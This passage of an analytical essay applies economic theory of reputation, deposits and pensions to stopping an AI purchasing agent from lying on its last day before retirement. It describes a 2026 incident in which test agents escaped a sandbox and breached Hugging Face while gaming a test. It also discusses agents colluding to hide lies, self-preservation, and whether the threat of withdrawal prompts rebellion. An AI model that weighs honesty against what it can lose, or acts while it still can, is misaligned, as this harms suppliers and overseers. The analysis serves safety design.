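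Better detection would not stop this lie, because an agent certain to be caught would still risk only 4.33. The audit has to reduce the gain. If the successor asks suppliers on day 6 to confirm every open promise, and this corrects four in five false ones before anyone acts on them, a lie told on day 5 gains an average of 2. That is less than the 3.90 at risk, so the agent complies. The audit comes too late to prevent gains made on the same day as the lie, which is a reason to hold large payments until after day 6.

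The shared identifier might give the agent something to lose on day 10, which neither the lighter workload nor the audit does. If a supplier discovers in August that the agent lied on 30 June, the old model will be gone, but the supplier can still refuse the successor's orders.

### Organisations that outlive their members

Firms and political parties lose members all the time without collapsing. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) explains this with overlapping games, in which people with finite careers belong to an organisation that outlasts them. They cooperate more than they would in a one-off encounter.

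Suppose an organisation has three members, each of whom stays for three periods, and one leaves at the end of every period. The newest member and the middle one contribute because if they didn't, the others might stop too, and both would still be there to suffer for it. The member about to leave has no such reason to contribute. That doesn't lead the other two to stop earlier, because they expected it and still have a future in the organisation, as no period is the last for everybody.

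Staggered departures therefore prevent unravelling but leave each member's own last period unprotected. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proves a more general result: players can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives and overlaps are long enough. That approximation leaves room for the lie the company is worried about, because one lie on the last day barely changes an average over a year. The five-day overlap is also short, so an outgoing agent caught on day 7 can lose only the three days it has left.

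Remaining members can do better if they can reward the one who is leaving. Helland, Hovi and Monkerud tested this in *Can exit prizes induce lame ducks to shirk less?* (2012), with 80 students in three-member groups of the kind just described. A member could give up 100 units so that all three received 60. In half the groups, the two who were staying could also vote to give the leaver a prize of 50, at no cost to themselves. In their last period, 15% of leavers contributed in the groups without the prize, compared with 75% in the groups with it.

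In theory, one lapse by anyone should have ended all contributions and prizes, but many leavers kept contributing after a lapse, so the students were not simply calculating. In the last two periods, computer programs replaced some members, and everyone knew that the programs would withhold the prize after any lapse. Even then, 42% of leavers contributed in the groups with a prize, and none did in the groups without one. Helland and colleagues suggest that the prize made people think about cooperation, whether or not they could still win it.

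Turnover alone also seems to help. In *Birth, death and public good provision*, Duffy and Lafky (2015) had students play in groups of four, mostly for 12 periods each. A token was worth 10 cents to a student who kept it, or 4 cents to every member if the student contributed it. In some groups all four members finished together, while in others a newcomer replaced one member every three periods. With turnover, contributions fell more slowly and students gave significantly more in their last period. A player who calculated only their own earnings would have given nothing in either kind of group, so such calculation does not explain the difference. Whatever does explain it may be absent in a language model.

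People rarely work out that a successor could hold them to account. In Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, each player in a long line made one choice and earned more if the next player cooperated. Except at the ends of the line, players earned 50 guilders each if everyone cooperated and 30 if nobody did. Players cooperated only 16% of the time, which rose to 37% when the instructions recommended cooperating as long as every earlier player had. An operator that wants the outgoing agent to consider its successor may therefore have to explain in the agent's instructions that the successor could hold it to account.

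The recommended rule was also harsh. When Offerman and colleagues simulated long lines using the strategies students wrote down under the recommendation, cooperation started at 37% and fell to 7%, because one defector led everyone who followed the rule to defect. A supplier that permanently blocked the identifier after one lie would also punish every later model for that lie.

### Names that outlive their owners

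A seller who is about to leave could have a reason to stay honest if the business name were worth money. *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990) shows how this can work even when each seller stays for only one period. In its model, if the customer doesn't trust the seller, both earn 0. If the customer trusts an honest seller, both earn 1. A seller who abuses that trust earns 2, and the customer loses 1.

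A seller with no name to protect takes the 2. Suppose instead that each seller buys the name for a price p on arrival and can resell it for p on leaving, provided that nobody has abused trust under it. An honest seller pays p, earns 1 and gets p back, for a total of 1. A dishonest seller pays p, earns 2 and is left with a worthless name, for a total of 2 − p. The honest seller makes more whenever p is above 1.

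The name keeps its price only while customers believe in it. In *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999), they have a better reason to do so because some sellers are better than others. Customers also cannot see when a name changes hands, so a good record carries some information and there is always a market for names. *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) adds a choice of effort and finds that old and young sellers have equal incentives to work hard. In the version with a fixed final period, opportunistic sellers make no effort in that period because there is no later buyer.

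The purchasing agent's identifier resembles such a name, but the old model doesn't own it and receives nothing for leaving it with a good reputation. According to *A Retrospective* (Itoh, 2016), a review of Kreps's work, a firm's name has a role only if the short-lived people who make decisions under it have a stake in its reputation. A shopkeeper has that stake because of the resale price, but a model has it only if it cares what happens to its successor.

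Even being able to sell a good name may not make sellers behave better. Filipovich (2002), in *Trading in Names under Moral Hazard*, studies economies with a known end and finds that trade in names never improves the quality customers receive and often makes it worse. If every seller were honest, a clean record would be worth nothing because it would distinguish nobody, so old sellers in these economies can have a reason to behave only if some young ones cheat.

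The same difficulty could weaken a shared identifier. If suppliers trusted new identifiers as readily as old ones, the company could register a new one after a scandal and the successor would lose very little. Suppliers might also give a clean record less weight once they knew that identifiers pass from model to model. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008) describes a similar drawback of trademark sales, which make good sellers more likely to receive a payment when they retire but lower the returns they can expect from their reputations while they work.

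### How much the old model must care

Let V now be the value of the successor's future under the identifier, and let s be the share of that value that the outgoing agent counts as its own. A false promise on 30 June gains the agent g. With probability q, someone traces the promise to the identifier and the successor loses V. The outgoing agent therefore complies when

g ≤ sqβV.

With V = 100 and the base numbers, the right-hand side is 89.1 × s, so s must be at least about 0.11 to deter a lie that gains 10. An agent that meets this condition on 30 June also complies on earlier days, when it also has its own work to lose. If the complaint took 30 days to arrive, the successor would lose less of its future and s would have to be about 0.15.

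This assumes that one lie destroys the successor's entire future. But the purchasing agent has a few dozen suppliers, and the one it deceived might be the only one to leave. The table gives the share needed when a traced lie loses the successor only part of V.

| Gain from the lie | Successor loses everything | Successor loses half | Successor loses a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
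| 10 | 0.11 | 0.22 | More than 1 |
| 50 | 0.56 | More than 1 | More than 1 |

Where the value in the table is above 1, even a model that valued its successor's future as much as its own would lie. Inherited reputation therefore strongly deters lying only if news of a lie spreads among suppliers or the company withdraws the identifier, which it has little reason to do once the model that lied has been retired.

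If s is zero, the surviving reputation restrains the operator but not the outgoing agent. The company would still lose suppliers over a lie told on 30 June, so it has good reason to audit the handover and limit payments.

### Whether models care about their successors

*A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) assumes that each generation has the preferences of a player who lives forever, which corresponds to s = 1. Language models may not satisfy this assumption.

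The experiments by Perrault and Wilder and by Hao and Ho suggest that s depends heavily on how the successor is described and on what the old model identifies with. A newly trained successor has different weights, so s might be close to zero for a model that identified with its own weights. Neither experiment put a successor's reputation at stake or produced a value of s that an operator could use.

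An operator could estimate s by telling some copies of the agent that the identifier ends with them, and others that a named successor will inherit it along with any complaints. The operator would then raise the gain from a false promise until each group began to lie. If the first group began at a gain of 8 and the second at 26, the 8 would measure the agent's reluctance to lie when nobody will suffer for it later. The difference of 18 would come from concern for the successor, so s would be 18/89.1, or about 0.20, if the agent believes the base numbers. This estimate would apply only to that model and that description of the successor.

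### Two keys and two budgets

Between days 6 and 10, a thief has two keys to steal instead of one. If each agent has its own daily spending limit of 10, together they can misuse 20 a day. This is a serious objection to copying the old permissions to the successor, but the company can divide them between the two agents instead. The outgoing agent could keep only the right to complete listed orders, the successor could take over new business, and one shared spending limit could cover both. The company should also revoke the old credential when the list is empty, even if that happens on day 8.

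### A successor with a reason to keep quiet

Penalizing the successor for its predecessor's lies makes it a worse auditor. If it finds a false promise on day 7 and reports it, suppliers may block the identifier it has just inherited. If it says nothing, the lie may never be discovered, so the two agents could cover it up without exchanging a message.

The company could promise that the successor will not have anything it reports held against it, and ask suppliers to agree. That would make reporting safe but remove the deterrent against lying for an outgoing agent that cares about the successor, because a reported lie would no longer harm the successor.

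A reduced penalty keeps some of both effects. Suppose the successor loses half of V for a lie it reports, and all of V for a lie it conceals if a supplier finds out. The successor then does better to report when the chance of discovery is above one half. If it finds and reports 90% of lies, the outgoing agent now needs an s of about 0.22 instead of 0.11. If an operator doubts that its model cares that much about its successor, the operator could give the audit to staff, who have no stake in the identifier's record.

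Either agent could also blame the other for a broken promise, because suppliers see only one identifier. *SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity system in which an agent keeps one lasting identity while its credentials and software change, and later changes cannot alter the attribution of past events. That would stop the company from escaping old complaints by changing the credential. It would not show which model made a promise, so the log also has to contain the model's version and the credential's serial number. Wang and colleagues report that their software only partly meets the design, with gaps in how it attributes past events.

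### Trust that the successor has not earned

Suppliers trust the identifier because of what the old model did, but the new model may behave differently, as Affonso's comparisons of successive models showed. Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential that verifies what an agent is "cannot guarantee" what it will do.

In the market for names that Tadelis describes, there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. Filipovich discusses a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which bad sellers prefer very good names, because a very good reputation takes longer to wear out. A developer does not choose a successor the way a seller chooses a name, but the inherited reputation would also wear out slowly, so a worse model could mislead suppliers for some time before they stopped trusting it because of its predecessor's record.

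Telling suppliers about the change would let them judge the new model for themselves. It might also weaken the incentive to leave a clean record, since *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* shows that the market for names can collapse when changes of ownership become public. That risk is probably smaller for the purchasing agent because the company, unlike an owner who sells and leaves, is still there to answer for its orders on 1 July.

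Choosing which tasks to give the successor first is harder. Cremer shows that it can be best to give the youngest members the most arduous work, and the compliance condition also supports this, because the successor has the most renewals to lose. But the company knows least about the successor. During the five days of overlap, a person could approve each promise the successor makes, and the company could compare the successor's decisions with the old model's on similar orders. Five days without a lie would be weak evidence of honesty, because a model that lied on one day in twenty would still have a 77% chance of achieving that. The company should therefore keep the approvals in place well after the old credential expires.

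## Penalties and benefits that outlast the credential

Renewal cannot deter the purchasing agent from lying on 30 June because the company has no further renewal to refuse the next morning. A deposit would give the agent something to lose even after its credential has expired and the old model has stopped running. A neutral party could hold the money until the end of August and keep it if a supplier proves that the agent lied. Delayed payment and legal liability also allow for evidence that arrives after the last window.

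### How large the deposit has to be

Let B be the deposit and p the probability that an offence leads to its loss. A lie gains the agent g and costs it an expected pB, so the deposit deters the lie when

pB ≥ g.

This condition does not depend on the agent's continuation value, so a deposit can deter as well on the last day as on the first. With g = 10 and p = 0.9, B must be at least 10/0.9, or about 11.1. This assumes the agent itself suffers the loss, which is often untrue.

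A deposit of 11.1 deters one lie but not two. If each lie has a separate 90% chance of discovery, telling a second raises the agent's chance of losing the deposit only from 90% to 99%. The second lie gains the agent another 10 but adds only about 1 to its expected loss. To make two lies unprofitable, the company would need a deposit of 20.2 or a rule that takes 11.1 for each discovered lie.

Economists call this problem marginal deterrence, and it goes back to Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974). In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (1989), Dickens, Katz and colleagues illustrate it with a thief who faces execution for taking $10 and so might as well take $10,000. They suggest making the share of the deposit that a worker loses depend on how serious the offence was.

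The deposit also has to cover more than the final day. If it applied only to 30 June, the agent would be honest that day and earn its ordinary 1, so lying on 29 June would risk an expected loss of only 0.89, and the agent would lie a day earlier instead. The deposit has to cover the last 12 days, from 19 June, so that on 18 June the agent still has enough honest work ahead for the threat of non-renewal to deter it from lying.

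A smaller deposit is enough if the company can also take back the gain. Suppose the company repays a misled supplier the discount that the agent obtained by lying, and the agent counts this as a cost. The agent then keeps the 10 only if nobody discovers the lie, so the deposit only has to be 10 × 0.1/0.9, or about 1.1. Refunds don't work when the agent has passed on a secret.

### How long to hold it

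The chance of losing the deposit depends on how long the neutral party holds it. Suppose suppliers discover 20% of false promises within a day of the credential's expiry, 50% within a week, 80% within 30 days and 90% within 60 days. The table gives the deposit needed to deter a false promise that would gain the agent 10. The last column applies if the deposit earns no interest and the agent values a payment tomorrow at 99% of the same payment today.

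| Held after expiry | Lies discovered by then | Deposit needed, with interest | Deposit needed, without interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20% | 50 | 50.5 |
| 7 days | 50% | 20 | 21.5 |
| 30 days | 80% | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| 60 days | 90% | 11.1 | 20.3 |

Holding the deposit longer catches more lies. Without interest, though, a longer wait also makes the refund worth less to the agent, so forfeiting it is a smaller loss. In this example, 30 days is the best of the four periods if the deposit earns no interest. Paying interest at the agent's discount rate prevents the wait from reducing the refund's value to the agent.

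Discovery can be slow even when a company has complete records. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment of a security test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent posted the first message on an unauthorised message board on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed such activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation.

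The investigation that uncovered the break-in began on 19 July, nine days after agents recovered working Hugging Face credentials and 68 days after the first message. A 30-day deposit would have covered the break-in but not the first message. The people who saw the early signs also did not make the significance of those signs clear to the people in charge of the response, so whoever holds a deposit needs a reliable way to hear about offences before returning it.

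### Pensions and late pay

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed a similar remedy for police officers and other officials who might take bribes. The government would pay them more than they could earn elsewhere and recover the cost through an entrance fee. It would also provide a pension that officers would forfeit if dismissed for misconduct, so an officer one day from retirement would still have a lot to lose.

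In 1979, the economist Edward Lazear extended the idea to ordinary careers. A firm can pay workers less than they produce when they are young and more when they are old, so that a worker caught cheating loses the high pay still to come. That high pay would also lead older workers to stay too long, which was Lazear's explanation for mandatory retirement. Hutchens (1987) notes in *A Test of Lazear's Theory of Delayed Payment Contracts* that, under the theory, such contracts are less likely in jobs where effort is easy to monitor.

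In *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, Akerlof and Katz (1986) compare deferred wages to a trust fund that a worker loses if caught shirking. The fund is large late in a career but close to zero at the start, so deferred wages alone don't stop new workers from shirking. They conclude that a firm should monitor new workers closely and reduce monitoring as the fund grows.

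Renewal has the opposite weakness, since it deters most when the agent has a long future and not at all in the last window. An operator could therefore combine the two. If the company set aside 0.2 of the purchasing agent's ordinary 1 a day, the fund would reach the necessary 11.1 after 56 days. During those weeks the prospect of renewal would provide most of the deterrence. By June the fund would be large enough to replace renewal, as long as the company waited until the end of August to pay out the money.

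### Why employers rarely ask for deposits

Deposits work less well in practice than the formula implies. Dickens and colleagues show that a firm free to set any deposit should spend nothing on monitoring, because a large enough deposit deters cheating even when the chance of discovery is tiny. Yet American businesses were spending about $12 billion a year on security, and deposits from workers were very rare. Akerlof and Katz mention that a newspaper considered it news when flight attendant trainees paid an airline $250 to $1,000 for a training course.

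Lack of cash can't fully explain this, since firms could at least take what workers have. A better explanation is that whoever holds a deposit may want to keep it. A supplier that could claim 11.1 for every broken promise would have a reason to report promises the agent never made, and after 1 July no one could ask the old model about them. Giving forfeited deposits to charity does not solve the problem because, as Dickens and colleagues point out, an employer could still threaten to report a worker who refused lower pay.

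They think the most plausible explanations are legal limits on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh punishments do to morale. The legal limits could also apply to an agreement between the purchasing company and its suppliers. Nobody knows whether anything like morale matters for a language model, but the staff who supervise the agent might object if one disputed order could cost their department a large deposit.

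An independent evaluator makes false claims less profitable. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard in which a customer pays for a job in advance and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the agent or back to the customer. Because payment to the agent is delayed, a job can be settled after the agent's credential has expired. The arrangement protects the customer only against faults the evaluator can find before releasing the money.

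### Stakes for agents that can change identity

Gatta and colleagues also analyse staking, in which an agent locks up money in proportion to the business it handles. If the agent steals, the system takes the stake, which is called slashing. The loss is permanent, even for an agent that can escape a bad reputation by changing identity.

The figures below use the settings from one of their numerical examples, scaled up so that the most trusted agent handles 100 in orders each period. It earns a fee of 6 for honest work, or it can steal 70. Locking up money costs it 3% of the stake per period. After a theft, it pays 5 to start again and handles only 1 in orders. A payment next period is worth 90% as much to it as the same payment today.

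If reputation changes very slowly, a stake of about 8 is enough to keep this agent honest while it expects to continue indefinitely. Most of its incentive to stay honest comes from the fees it would otherwise lose, worth about 58 in total.

An agent about to be retired has no future fees to protect and never has to pay for a fresh start. Stealing would earn it 70 minus the stake, and working honestly would earn it 6 minus the cost of locking up the stake, so it takes a stake of about 66 to deter theft. The model assumes that the system slashes every thief's stake. If the system caught only 90% of thieves, the stake would have to rise to about 74, which is more than the agent could steal.

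Gatta and colleagues find that forcing a caught agent to start again under a new identity usually deters more theft than letting it keep part of its old reputation. A retiring agent will not use either identity, so this choice makes no difference to it. Retirement therefore removes every penalty in their model except the loss of its stake.

Stakes also make honest work more expensive. A stake of 8 costs the agent about 0.24 a period, or 4% of its fee, while a stake of 66 costs about 2, or a third of the fee. A larger stake leaves the agent less to gain from good service, and Gatta and colleagues show that the effort an honest agent chooses never rises with the stake and may fall. They advise setting the stake no higher than deterrence requires and paying interest on it, or accepting assets that have few other uses.

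Slashing punishes theft but not poor work. In their model, an agent benefits from good service only through the reputation it builds, so in its last window it would make only the minimum effort, even with a stake large enough to keep it from stealing. With a deposit forfeited only for proven lies, the purchasing agent might stay honest but stop comparing prices.

### Who loses the money

A language model has no bank account, so in practice the company would post the purchasing agent's deposit. The deposit gives the company a reason to supervise its agent and compensates suppliers if supervision fails. It deters the model only if the company's possible loss affects the model's choices.

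Let s again be the share of the loss that the model counts as its own. The condition becomes spB ≥ g. With s = 0.1, the company would have to post a deposit of 111 instead of 11.1 to deter the same lie, and with s = 0, no deposit would deter it.

Some models might count the loss in full. An agent told to minimise the company's costs has a reason to avoid forfeiting the company's money if it counts a deposit lost in August as part of the cost of an order placed in June, and the company can instruct it to do so. But a model that pursues only its immediate score, or that doubts anyone will trace the lie, may still ignore the loss. The company would have to test whether a larger deposit reduced lying, as it would when measuring the model's concern for its successor.

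A deposit can still protect suppliers when the prospect of losing it doesn't affect the model's behavior. A company that stands to lose 111 has reason to pay someone to check the agent's promises in the last 12 days and block false ones. Legal liability gives the company a similar reason without tying up money in advance, if suppliers can identify the company and it can pay. A deposit is more useful when the controller is anonymous and may have disappeared by August.

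### What a model could lose after retirement

A model may continue to exist after retirement ends its work. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The company could use them to run a retired model again. It is also exploring how to give past models some concrete means of pursuing their interests.

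Anthropic has not only stored Claude Opus 3 but also kept it available to paying users and, on request, through the API. It has not committed to doing the same for every model. The cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number, so most retired models will probably not remain available.

These benefits can deter misconduct only if a model could lose them by misbehaving. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights covers every released model regardless of conduct, so a model that lied on 30 June would still be covered. The promise may still give a model less to gain from resisting replacement.

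Continued access could work more like a pension. Suppose a developer decided each autumn which retired models to run again, and excluded any that had deceived people in their final weeks. If a model valued running again at 100 and put its chance of selection at 5%, it would expect to lose 0.9 × 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, by lying, so it would still lie for a gain of 10. It would have to put its chance above about 11% for the rule to deter that lie. Anthropic's published commitments contain no such rule, and a model in an ordinary purchasing job might reasonably put its chance far below 11%.

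The promise also has to be credible to the model. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a developer could delete a retired model without anyone knowing. It proposes that developers register a digital fingerprint of the weights and regularly publish a short mathematical proof that they still hold the matching file. The proof reveals nothing about the file's contents, so an auditor would have to confirm that the file was the real model and not a string of zeros. The post estimates that storage would cost about $10,000 over 30 years, well under 0.1% of the cost of training.

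Threatening to delete a misbehaving model's weights would create a penalty after retirement, but it could backfire. *Do not delete your misaligned AGI*, an earlier forum post, argues that a model that expects to be deleted if caught has more reason to deceive people and try to escape. A model that expects to be stored has a reason to cooperate, because it could be rewarded later. A small reward might be enough for some models, because they could achieve most of their goals with few resources. A developer would therefore do better to always preserve the weights and withhold only extra benefits, such as continued access.

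In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström warns that unconditional preservation might be reckless if a deployed model turns out to have extremely dangerous abilities, for example in building biological weapons, because someone could steal the weights or the model could escape. One reader in the forum discussion suggests storing such a model offline, as laboratories store smallpox. Häggström accepts that this may sometimes make sense but doesn't want an earlier promise to distort the decision. If developers share this view, promises of preservation are least certain for the most dangerous models, which are also the ones that most need a reason to cooperate.

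### Whether withdrawal teaches models to act while they can

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved and barred researchers from using it. Some people on social media predicted that later models would learn a dangerous lesson from this. They compared it to a parable in which lateness and treason are both punished by death, so people who are already late may as well rebel. A model that expected to be withdrawn for any offence might likewise decide to commit a serious one.

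A 2026 forum post, *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior*, disputes this. Its argument has four premises:

1. Developers soon retire models that behave well too. Publicly deployed OpenAI and Anthropic models have lasted a median of about a year and a half, and recent ones less.
2. Internal research versions stop running even sooner.
3. If a model has values about the real world, almost all the opportunity to realise them lies in the long-run future, provided that nobody builds a hostile superintelligence first.
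4. Developers keep the weights, as OpenAI did in this case, so a withdrawn model might still have a part in that future.

If all four are true, withdrawal takes away a few months of work that a model would soon have lost anyway, while serious misconduct endangers the future it cares about.

The first premise fits the record. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lasted about 14 months. But a model withdrawn after two months would still lose a year of work, worth about 97 in the base example, so withdrawal is a small loss only near the end of a model's service. The premise also weakens withdrawal as a deterrent, because the threat of losing its job gives a model little reason to behave well if well-behaved models soon lose theirs too.

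The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which many models may not fit. OpenAI found that the agents in the incident were largely trying to cheat on a test, and some kept going for days after they had the answer because they misunderstood how the test was graded. A model that wants only a high score doesn't care about the distant future, but it doesn't care about staying deployed either, so it would not learn the dangerous lesson. A model that values its own continued operation could learn it, but for that model a stored file may be poor compensation.

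The post's best case is a model with long-run goals, but it also matters what those goals are. If the model wants roughly what people want, a good future serves its values whether or not anyone runs it again. A model with other goals may get nothing from safe development by humans unless they later choose to reward it, and no developer has promised to do that.

The fourth premise was true of the withdrawn model in August 2026, when OpenAI described its weights as quarantined but did not say how long it would keep them. Anthropic's promise would cover a similar prototype only if the company had put it to significant internal use.

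Even if the argument is sound, it shows only what a model with such values should conclude. The post acknowledges that models might make the same mistake as the people it criticises. Later models may well train on those people's comments, and a purchasing agent that had learned from them could act on the parable on 30 June without working through the four premises.
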